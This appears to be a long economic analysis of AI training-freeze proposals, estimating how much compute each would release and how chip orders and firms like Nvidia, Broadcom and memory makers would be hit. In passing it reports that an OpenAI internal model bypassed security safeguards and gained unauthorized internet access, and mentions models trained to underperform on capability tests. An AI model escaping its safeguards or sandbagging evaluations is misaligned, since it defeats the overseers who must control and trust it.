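If R&D takes 50–70% of the labs' compute, converting four-fifths of that share to serving users would multiply their serving capacity by 1.8 to 2.9. The effect on orders for new chips would depend on how quickly customers used the extra capacity.

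## What exactly would a training freeze stop?

A training freeze could free about a quarter of the world's AI compute or almost none of it, depending on its rules. The best-known proposals range from a six-month pause on training the largest models to a treaty with chip inspections, and some of the most widely quoted don't call for a freeze.

### What the proposals ask for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limit the pause to training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Other research could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because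 the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller ones without monitoring. It would also restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors would track AI chips and check whether monitored sites were running existing models or training new ones.

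The treaty's ban would cover training runs far smaller than those at the frontier. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, 10^24 operations cost about $2.2 million on H100s, and a cluster as large as Colossus 1 could complete them in roughly five hours. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 10 to 50 times as many operations.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives the full text as one sentence, with no limit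 on operations or chips. A lab could read it as permitting every model it currently plans, while a strict regulator could read it as banning most frontier research, since nobody knows in advance which experiment will lead to superintelligence.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 asks for less in the short run, and signing it didn't commit anyone to stop a training run. The signatories want the US government to work with other countries on technical and regulatory tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier labs, a little under half of them from Anthropic. Amodei and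 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

Amodei wrote in September that by pacing he doesn't mean halting model training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

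A month after that filing, Anthropic did slow down alone to a limited extent, delaying pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. These two delays are the closest real examples of a training freeze.

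Outside researchers have proposed firmer limits. The first option in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, is a temporary rule that labs may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. A milder option would reserve at least 70% of each lab's compute for customers and 25% for safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) models a rule that, from January 2027, would let a lab use at most 15% of its compute to make its models more capable.

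### How much compute each scope covers

The table sorts possible freezes by what they would stop. The percentages are shares of the roughly 16 million H100e operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Scope | What would stop | Closest proposals | Most it could release | Likely release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Large final runs | Final training runs above a compute threshold | 2023 open letter | 2–6% | Close to zero |
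| (b) All frontier training | Pretraining and post-training of frontier models, including reinforcement learning and unreleased models | Draft treaty's cap on operations | 5–14% | Close to zero if experiments continue |
| (c) All frontier R&D | All frontier training, plus experiments, data generation and research by AI agents | AI Futures Project's customers-only rule | 19–27% | 8–15% if safety research continues |
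| (d) Chip growth | Additions to the world's stock of AI chips | None of those above | None of the existing stock | None of the existing stock |

The ranges for large final runs and for all frontier R&D are the earlier estimates, which cover only the five biggest labs. The treaty would also bind every other developer, and nobody has measured how much training above 10^24 operations those developers do.

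The range for all frontier training is the least certain, because labs don't publish how much compute they use on models they never release. Denain and Wu's estimates of final runs already include post-training, so this category adds only unreleased models and smaller updates to released ones. If we assume that all frontier training takes between a quarter and a half of R&D compute, it comes to 5–14% of the world total. The true figure could be close to the one for final runs alone.

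The treaty's cap is written as a threshold, like the 2023 letter's, but it belongs in the second row because 10^24 operations is so low that hardly any frontier model could be trained under it. The treaty's restrictions on research would also stop part of the work in the third row. The superintelligence statement could fit either row, depending on who enforced it, and "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't fit any of them.

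Halting all frontier R&D would free 19–27% of the world's compute only if labs could do no research at all. Under the minimums of 70% for serving and 25% for safety research, serving would rise from 30–50% of the labs' compute now to 70%. Since the five labs have about 38% of the world's compute, customers would gain 8–15% of the world total. The labs would keep the remaining 30% of their compute for research, mostly on safety.

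Larsen and Dean get a similar result from an invented but realistic example. Their lab starts with 66% of its compute going to capabilities research, including a small amount of serving whose output feeds back into training, and 19% to other serving. The reallocation cuts the first share to 20% and raises the second to 51%. Of the 46 percentage points that leave capabilities research, 32 go to customers and the rest to safety research and to software that monitors for misuse. If all five labs did the same, customers would gain about 12% of the world's compute.

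Unlike the other three scopes, halting chip growth would free no existing chips. The world's stock of computing capacity tripled in 2025. At that pace, a one-year halt would prevent the addition of twice as much capacity as the world had at the start. Under the other three scopes, the stock would keep growing during the freeze. AI Futures Project mentions compute supply as a possible target for regulation but doesn't recommend starting there.

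The AI Futures Project warns that an international pause agreed without preparation might require countries to shut down most of their GPUs for a time, because inspectors would have no quick way to confirm what the chips were being used for. That would interrupt inference as well as training.

### Why a narrow freeze might release almost nothing

A lab that can't start its next big training run still has the chips, and often a contract to pay for them. It also has a long list of experiments it lacked the compute to try. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, enough for more than 2,000 training runs just below the treaty's limit. A ban on larger runs alone would therefore leave plenty of permitted work. The treaty's research restrictions would stop labs from shifting their chips to that work.

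OpenAI's R&D compute grew in 2025 even though GPT-5 very likely needed less training than GPT-4.5, so a lab can cut back on its largest runs without using less compute overall. But reinforcement learning had become an unusually good use of chips by then, and a lab under a freeze might not find another use as good.

A limit on pretraining alone would leave labs even more room. In November 2026 Pachocki suggested that labs agree not to go below a certain level of pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Labs could keep using reinforcement learning to improve their models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training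 perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

Larsen and colleagues also point out that labs would have a reason to keep looking for better pretraining methods, since they could use them as soon as the limit ended or someone broke it. That research needs chips. Labs could also game a limit on loss. For example, a lab could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, and its measured loss would be infinite. The three expect auditors to catch anything that obvious but worry about subtler tricks. They still favor the proposal, because it would slow development somewhat and labs could add further limits later.

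Anthropic's own delay raises the same question. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum thread *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use the compute to post-train them. There is no public evidence that it did, and another commenter thought an employee would expose such a trick. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems. That explains what some of the people who would have worked on pretraining did instead, but not how Anthropic used the chips.

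Even a narrow freeze would probably shift some compute to serving customers. Labs have been limiting usage at busy times, so they could earn money by using chips intended for final training runs to serve subscribers instead. How much compute they would shift depends on how long they expect the freeze to last. During a six-month pause, a lab would want to keep experimenting so that it could start a better run as soon as the pause ended. If the ban looked permanent, experiments meant to guide larger models would lose most of their purpose, and the lab would have good reason to move the chips used for them to serving, or to research that makes existing models cheaper to run.

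Enforcement has to be quite precise to catch final runs. In a longer version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that strong auditing could hold the error in a lab's reported compute use to about 6%, even if the lab tried to cheat. By the estimates above, final runs take only about 5–16% of a lab's total compute, so an error of 6% of the total could hide a large part of them, or all of them at a lab near the bottom of that range. The same error would matter much less for a cap on R&D compute as a whole.

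### Work that is hard to classify

Labs often retrain models that are already in use, to fix security flaws or stop them from giving dangerous answers. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide whether to count only the operations used for the update or add them to those used to train the original model. A lab can make a model much more capable through a series of small updates if each is counted separately, but adding them to the original total bans every repair to a model that was already over the limit.

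OpenAI's first reasoning models show how much an update can do. Epoch AI assumed that the updates that produced them used 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. At those rates, updating a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train would take between 9 × 10^22 and 2.7 × 10^24 operations. If only the update counted, the treaty's threshold would permit the low end of that range, under monitoring, and ban the high end.

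Fine-tuning by customers is easier to exempt because it usually takes little compute. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of a company's documents takes 6 × 10^20 operations, far below the level at which the treaty would begin monitoring. A freeze that covered fine-tuning would free very few chips and annoy a lot of businesses.

Smaller models are a harder problem for rules based on size. A ban on models that used more training compute than GPT-4.5 would probably have allowed GPT-5, which is more capable. A regulator could lower the threshold every year as training methods improve, but each reduction would affect more developers who are far from the frontier. Limits based on measured capability avoid this problem, though a lab might train a model to do badly on the test. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect that.

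If all five labs devoted 25% of their compute to safety research, it would use nearly a tenth of the world's total, more than the highest estimate for their final training runs. Much of this work also makes models more useful, and a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research. AI Futures Project would address this by requiring labs to publish the results and most of the code, so if a lab used its safety allowance to improve its products, competitors could copy the research. The group would start with an allowance of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if labs misused all of it. Larsen and Dean are stricter and count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.

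### Research by AI agents

The hardest case is research done by the models. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures Claude's share of the work, which could be much larger or smaller than its share of R&D compute.

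An agent that designs an experiment or writes training code is a finished model being run, so its work is inference. A freeze on training wouldn't stop that work and might increase it, since a lab could use the idle chips to run more agents. Under the draft treaty, chip inspectors would first ask whether a site is training models or running them. If they asked nothing else, they would approve a site running agents that were working on the next model.

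Rules based on purpose can deal with this. Dean and Larsen count coding agents as internal inference and would have labs record which research jobs each agent starts. AI Futures Project's customers-only rule would exclude agents working for the lab itself. But a lab could pay another company to run the agents, or to generate training data and sell it back, and the lab's records would list that company as an ordinary customer. To prevent this, AI Futures Project would have labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything customers send them. A lab could also generate as much data as possible before the freeze began.

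Another approach is to restrict which models may do research. AI Futures Project suggests allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times reports that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days.

Waiting periods could slow AI development considerably, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But waiting periods would free almost no compute, because the lab could run an older model on the same chips while it waited.

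## How far would chip orders fall?

A training freeze could cut chip orders by a larger percentage than the share of compute it frees, because a year's orders only add to the existing stock of chips. The difference is modest if the stock is growing fast, but if it is growing slowly, a freeze could stop orders altogether for a while.

### Orders are additions to a stock

Suppose the world has 100 chips, frontier labs use 25 of them for R&D, and buyers plan to have 300 a year from now, so they will order 200. If every use grows at the same rate, R&D would take 75 of the 300. A freeze on all frontier R&D would therefore reduce the number needed to 225. The world already has 100, including the 25 that the labs can now use to serve customers, so buyers would order 125 instead of 200. Orders would fall by 37.5%, although the freeze released only 25% of the existing chips.

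Write s for the share of the stock that the freeze releases and g for the planned growth of the stock over the year, so that g = 2 when the stock triples. Starting from a stock of 1, and ignoring chips that wear out or retire:

planned orders = g

orders under a freeze = (1 − s)(1 + g) − 1 = g − s(1 + g)

fall in orders = s(1 + g) ÷ g = s + s ÷ g

In the last form, s represents the new chips that labs would have bought for R&D and no longer need. The term s ÷ g represents old R&D chips that replace new ones, which can happen only once. In the second year of the example, buyers had planned to order 600 chips, increasing their stock from 300 to 900. Under the freeze, they order 450, increasing it from 225 to 675, so orders are 25% lower than planned.

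Reuse affects only the s ÷ g part, so if labs could convert just four-fifths of the released chips to serving within the year, orders would fall 35% in the first year instead of 37.5%. A narrow freeze that released 5% of the stock would reduce orders by 7.5%.

| Planned growth of the stock in a year | 5% released | 15% released | 25% released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples (g = 2) | 7.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
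| Grows 2.5-fold (g = 1.5) | 8% | 25% | 42% |
| Doubles (g = 1) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Grows 30% (g = 0.3) | 22% | 65% | Orders stop |

In the bottom right case, buyers planned to have 130 chips. After the freeze they need 97.5 and already have 100, so they order nothing all year. Other uses take thirteen months to absorb the 25 released chips if they grow 30% a year, but about three months if they triple every year.

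The labs would hold the released chips, and other companies might not rent them. If only the labs' own customers used these chips, and their usage quadrupled every year, they would need all the released chips in roughly five to nine months. That is still less than a year, so the first-year figures hardly change.

### How fast the stock is growing

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but it may not keep growing that fast. Epoch AI noted that 70% growth in spending suggests anything from a doubling to a tripling of capacity. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips began to ship. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs, equal to an eighth of the capacity operating at the end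 of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

If annual additions keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will grow about 2.6-fold in 2027. A freeze that released 25% of the stock at the start of that year would reduce orders by 41%.

The fall could be larger because the leading labs have been adding compute faster than everyone else. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, while the biggest cloud companies' capital spending has grown about 70% a year. Suppose that without a freeze, R&D compute would quadruple from 25 chips to 100, while total compute would triple from 100 chips to 300. Buyers would then order 200 new chips. Under a freeze, they would need only the 200 chips for other uses. They would already have 100, including the 25 freed from R&D, so they would order 100 more, a fall of 50%.

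A temporary freeze mostly delays orders. If the 25% freeze in the first example ended after one year, the world would have 225 chips and would still want 900 a year later. Buyers would order 675, or 12.5% more than they had planned for that year, if factories could make that many. Over the two years, they would buy the same 800 chips as without a freeze.

### A fall compared with what?

All these percentages compare orders with what buyers had planned, and buyers had planned large increases. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% in a year, with $107.6 billion of it from data centers. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue to grow roughly 75% in its fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027. If sales came in 37.5% below that forecast, they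 would still be 9% higher than the year before. They would shrink only if they fell more than 43% below the forecast.

Chip revenue could also fall because prices drop, even if the number of chips sold does not. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers have reached $390 billion. Since Nvidia must pay for those parts anyway, it has good reason to cut prices and keep shipping, and its gross margin of about 75% leaves plenty of room to do so.

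### The shortage would absorb some of the released chips

The formula assumes that buyers already have all the chips they want, but in 2026 they didn't. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. By May, GPU-hour prices across the market had risen about 30% since the start of 2026.

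Short-term prices for newer chips moved much more. In April, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) reported in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* that Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour to rent, up 48% in 60 days. He also cited a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029.

The shortage lasted into the fall. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, told analysts in November that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the call. Only the most extreme renewals doubled in price, and Nvidia benefits if buyers believe that old chips hold their value. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)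 gives less dramatic figures, including a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour. The transaction price of $2.74 is 17% above SemiAnalysis' figure for March, though the two may cover different kinds of contract.

Released chips would fill some of this unmet demand before they replaced any new orders. In the 100-chip example, if serving and all other uses outside frontier R&D would grow 3.5-fold given enough chips, they would need 262.5 chips. Buyers would then order 162.5, and orders would fall by about 19% instead of 37.5%. If those uses would grow fourfold, buyers would still order all 200 chips. Growth that fast is plausible, given how far demand for inference exceeded capacity in May.

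Buyers are queuing for new chips too. Kress said Nvidia charges all its customers the same price and ships when a buyer has financing and a site ready for the equipment. If a lab gave up its place, Nvidia could offer the chips to the next customer with a building and power. Canceled orders might therefore have little effect on shipments for several quarters.

#### The labs caused part of the shortage

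High chip rental prices make unmet demand from other users look larger than it is. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the tight supply, and both have spent more on R&D compute than on serving users. SemiAnalysis adds that labs have renewed their leases on old chips, which has kept those chips off the rental market. A full R&D freeze would remove much of the demand that created the shortage.

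Some of the rise in rents also came from higher costs. Memory prices soared in early 2026, and server makers raised their prices even more. Some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned new installations, which left fewer chips to rent. Usage limits and outages are better evidence of unmet demand than rents are, and Anthropic had both. OpenAI canceled some products for lack of compute, according to Tunguz.

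By a rough calculation, rents might fall by a quarter if a training freeze released 25 of every 100 chips. The other uses would then have a third more capacity, and rents would have to fall that far for customers to take it all, assuming they rent 1% more for each 1% cut in price. An H100 would rent for about $2.06 an hour instead of $2.74. That is still above the low of October 2025, when companies were buying chips at a record pace.

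SemiAnalysis thinks customers are currently not very sensitive to price. If a 1% price cut increases use by only 0.5%, rents would have to fall 44%, to about $1.54, and some operators would probably postpone new purchases. SemiAnalysis has a stake in the rental business because it arranges GPU rentals and sells data about them, but its view here implies a worse outcome for that business.

### Would use keep growing without new models?

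The formula also assumes that a freeze on new models leaves growth in every other use unchanged. If customers want more compute mainly because models keep improving, that growth will slow. The table shows the fall in first-year orders if buyers had planned to triple the stock.

| Growth in uses other than frontier R&D | 5% released | 15% released | 25% released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | None | 1% | 19% |
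| 3-fold, as planned | 7.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| 2-fold | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 1.5-fold | 79% | 86% | 94% |

Chip orders depend far more on growth in use than on the amount of compute a freeze releases. Even a freeze that released no chips would halve orders if growth in use dropped from threefold to twofold, because buyers with 100 chips would order 100 more instead of 200. So a narrow ban on large training runs could do great damage to chip makers if use stopped growing for lack of better models, even though the ban looks almost harmless in the simple formula.

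#### Evidence that new models drive demand

In another post from the spring, Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 "preceded or coincided with" a jump in the rental price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. The price rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. This is weak evidence because labs release models so often that almost any jump will come near a release. The labs may also have rented the extra chips themselves to prepare for a launch.

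Tokens per user rose roughly fivefold, and much of that rise depended on models that could reason and work as agents, which suggests a stronger link between new models and usage. Without new models, people would keep signing up and existing users would hand over more of their work, but another rise that large would be harder to reach.

Falling prices encourage people to use AI more. A freeze would also slow that fall, since most of it in Zhu's data came from better models. Labs could still afford to cut the prices of existing models, and they would have a reason to, because the freeze would free up chips that had been used for training.

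On the other hand, a small new model reduces demand for chips when it can do the work of a large old one with less compute. A freeze that stopped labs from training smaller replacements would force customers to keep running the larger models, which would support chip orders.

#### Evidence that adoption lags behind

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. Companies have to reorganize work, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and none of this requires a new model. If they are right, demand could grow for years with today's models. But they also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Businesses may run out of checkable tasks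 to give AI while they still have open-ended work to do.

SemiAnalysis says it spends heavily on coding agents, but that many of the largest US companies have barely noticed them. Adoption could therefore still grow a great deal. SemiAnalysis also found that open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 had added to the shortage. Those models were less capable than the best closed ones, so many customers evidently had work that didn't need the most capable models. But the open-weight models were also new, and a freeze with a low threshold would have stopped their developers from training them.

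Anthropic's large customers seem to be partway through adopting AI. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend around nine times as much. They may have extended the same tools to more employees or responded to better models. Anthropic released several models during that year, so the figure fits either explanation.

#### Anthropic's slow quarter

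Anthropic's revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% growth the quarter before. This slowdown might seem to show what happens when a lab's models stop impressing people. Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to a period of weaker quality relative to rivals. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that use dips in the summer.

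But Anthropic kept releasing models that quarter, and its customers could switch to competitors. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as each new release changes which is better. Price matters as well. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens in mid-August, after OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth.

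This evidence shows that customers switch quickly between models, not that they use less AI. If one lab falls behind, its rivals buy the chips it no longer needs, but if all labs stopped together, no lab would fall behind and customers would have no better model to switch to. A freeze that covered only some labs would look more like Anthropic's slow quarter, with work and chip orders moving to the labs that could still release models.

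Total use seems to have kept growing. Kress said that weekly tokens on OpenRouter had risen 3.5-fold in three months and 35-fold in a year, while token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Even if prices fell that much within those three months, spending would have risen about 40%. OpenRouter's customers probably aren't typical, because they are unusually willing to switch models and try new ones. The 47% quarterly growth that disappointed Anthropic's investors would still be nearly fivefold growth if it lasted a year.

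Nobody has observed what happens to demand when every leading lab stops releasing models. Based on the evidence, demand would probably keep growing rapidly in the first year of a freeze, since so many companies have only just started to use agents. Growth of 2.5-fold to threefold that year seems reasonable, compared with the threefold growth planned. That pace would be harder to sustain in the second and third years, as the easier jobs ran out.

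Chip orders would depend on how long buyers expected a freeze to last. An operator that expects to use a chip for around six years has to guess how much work there will be for it in the early 2030s. A six-month pause would hardly change that guess, but a ban that looked permanent could lead operators to cut orders immediately, even while their existing chips were fully booked.

### Three scenarios

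The scenarios below cover the first year of a freeze and assume that buyers had planned to triple the stock. The last column applies each fall to Nvidia's planned revenue growth of 75%, as a stand-in for the industry. The ranges come from varying the assumptions, so they aren't confidence intervals.

| Scenario | Share of compute released | Growth in other uses | Fall from planned orders | Sales compared with the year before |
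|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0–5% | 3-fold | 0–8% | 61–75% higher |
| Middle | 8–15% | 2.5- to 3-fold | 12–44% | Between 2% lower and 54% higher |
| Severe | 19–27% | 1.5- to 2-fold | 69–95% | 46–91% lower |

In the **mild** case, governments ban only the largest training runs, or the pause is short. Labs move most of the affected chips to experiments, customers continue to adopt existing models, and operators expect the freeze to end. Buyers who are short of chips could easily take the few that are freed, so a fall in orders near zero is more likely than one of 8%.

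In the **middle case**, labs must stop research that makes models more capable but may continue safety research. This releases 12% of compute to customers, growth in use slows a little to 2.75-fold, and chip orders fall 29%. A halt on all frontier R&D would have a similar effect if other uses still tripled, cutting orders by 29–41%. The middle case is the best guess for the first year of any freeze that covers R&D as a whole.

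In the **severe** scenario, all frontier R&D stops, nobody expects it to resume soon, and use grows at most half to two-thirds as fast as planned. Most of the fall in orders comes from the slowdown in use. If use grew threefold, even the highest release of compute in this scenario would reduce orders by only 41%. The 2026 shortage makes such a sharp slowdown unlikely within a year, but a loss of confidence among the companies that pay for data centers could have the same effect on orders.

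The drop in orders also depends on when a freeze starts. If it started after the buildout had slowed to 30% growth a year, releasing 15% of the world's compute would reduce orders by 65%, even if customers' use grew as planned.

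## Which chipmakers, memory makers and foundries are most exposed?

Nvidia has the most revenue at stake in a training freeze, since nearly all its sales come from data centers. Spending on new chip factories and their equipment would probably fall by the largest percentage. Memory makers could lose much of their profit even if they sold as many chips as before, because the AI buildout has pushed memory prices so high.

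| Company | AI-related share of revenue | Main customers | Training or serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 93% from data centers (August–October 2026) | Cloud companies, frontier labs | Both |
| Broadcom | 31% (fiscal 2025) | Google and a few other chip designers | Both |
| AMD | 48% from data centers, including ordinary processors (2025) | Cloud companies, OpenAI | Leans toward serving |
| SK Hynix | HBM was over 40% of DRAM sales (late 2024) | Nvidia | Both |
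| Micron | About 18% from HBM (June–August 2025) | Nvidia, AMD | Both |
| TSMC | High teens, from AI accelerators (2025) | Nvidia, Apple, Broadcom | Both |
| ASML | Not reported | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix | Indirect |

The older percentages come from the companies' own results and have probably risen since at Broadcom, AMD and TSMC. They may not have at the memory makers, because the price of ordinary DRAM, the memory used in phones and PCs, has also risen sharply.

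### Nvidia

Data centers brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The biggest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of that, and smaller cloud companies, businesses and governments for the other $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

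It's harder to say how much of this depends on frontier labs. Nvidia reports that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the half-year to July, but direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies. In the same filing, Nvidia says an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so it is probably that company.

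On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Kress said she expected the labs that Nvidia supports financially to contribute roughly a quarter of its business next year. If those labs put 50–70% of their compute into R&D, that R&D would account for 13–18% of Nvidia's expected sales. The share for all frontier R&D must be higher, since Google and Meta buy chips without Nvidia's financial support.

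Nvidia's systems handle both training and inference. Huang, its chief executive as of August, contrasted them with rivals' custom chips, many of which he called specific to inference. That was partly a sales pitch, because Google's and Amazon's chips also train frontier models. A freeze would make few of Nvidia's products obsolete, but chips that labs no longer needed for research could compete with new ones.

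#### How much of a fall Nvidia could absorb

In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in fiscal 2028, but the company expected only 70% growth because it couldn't get enough parts. It has since raised its forecast to 75%. If customers do want twice as much, their orders could fall 12.5% short of their forecasts before Nvidia sold less than it now expects. The actual gap between demand and supply may be smaller, because buyers often order more than they need during a shortage.

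Part of the planned growth also comes from selling more equipment for each gigawatt of data center. Nvidia puts its potential revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for its Blackwell generation and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. A complete switch to Vera Rubin would deliver 75% revenue growth with only about 9% more gigawatts. Under a freeze, a cloud company with spare chips could put off that switch, or it could go ahead because the newer systems produce more tokens from the same power supply.

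Long contracts would slow any fall in chip demand. Amazon is taking 2 million more GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028, and Huang said companies now have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead.

Nvidia has also made long-term commitments to its suppliers. Its promised purchases rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mostly because of memory, and then to $390 billion in October. Of the July total, $92 billion is due by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion later, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

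Those dates allow a rough estimate of whether Nvidia could use all its supplies in a freeze. By the end of fiscal 2028, it would have received $179 billion of supplies under the July commitments, on top of $32 billion already in inventory, for a total of $211 billion. If sales grow 75% and gross margins stay near the 72–73% Nvidia forecast in August, the products it sells over those eighteen months will cost it about $270 billion. If fiscal 2028 sales were 29% below plan, as in the middle scenario for a freeze, that cost would fall to about $211 billion, just enough to use up the inventory and everything Nvidia had committed to buy as of July.

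In that scenario, Nvidia would have a surplus if much of the $111 billion of supply it has added to its commitments since July arrives before 2028. In the severe scenario, where orders fall 69–95%, the July commitments alone would leave a surplus of roughly $80–135 billion, more than the $77.5 billion of operating profit Nvidia made in its latest quarter. It wouldn't have to write off the whole amount, because it could use some of the memory in later products, resell it or persuade suppliers to deliver later.

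Without write-offs, how far Nvidia's profit falls depends on whether it sells fewer chips or charges less for them. If it had sold 29% fewer chips at the same prices in the latest quarter, operating profit would have been about 32% lower. If it had cut prices by 29% and sold the same number, operating profit would have been 43% lower, because its costs wouldn't have changed.

### Broadcom, Google and AMD

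Broadcom turns other companies' designs into finished chips, the most important of which is Google's TPU. About $20 billion of Broadcom's $64 billion in fiscal 2025 revenue came from AI. Much of the rest came from business software and ordinary networking chips, which a freeze would barely affect. But Broadcom's AI sales depend on far fewer customers than Nvidia's do. Anthropic is among the biggest users of the TPU, and Broadcom would bear losses if Anthropic defaulted on its leases.

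A freeze would shift Google's orders from the training version of the TPU to the inference version. TSMC needs several months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged chip, so training chips already in production would still arrive. Google has little to lose as a chip designer because it earns most of its money from advertising, and buying fewer TPUs would save it cash.

AMD leans more toward serving than Nvidia does, since its accelerators have typically had more memory than Nvidia's chips of the same generation. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years and received the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as the deployment proceeds. A lab that lost its research program might slow a deal like that. AMD has also benefited from the chip shortage, because buyers who can't get enough from Nvidia need a second supplier. If chips became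 plentiful, some of those buyers might go back to using only Nvidia.

### Memory makers

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. Their volumes look fairly safe in a mild freeze, since chips need fast memory for serving at least as much as for training. Prices are a bigger risk. Kress said in August that Nvidia faced "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and that prices would rise further next year. Largely for that reason, she expected Nvidia's gross margin to drop from 75% to 71–72% by the quarter that ends in January. That drop would equal $4–5 billion of gross profit on the $130 billion of sales Nvidia now forecasts for that quarter.

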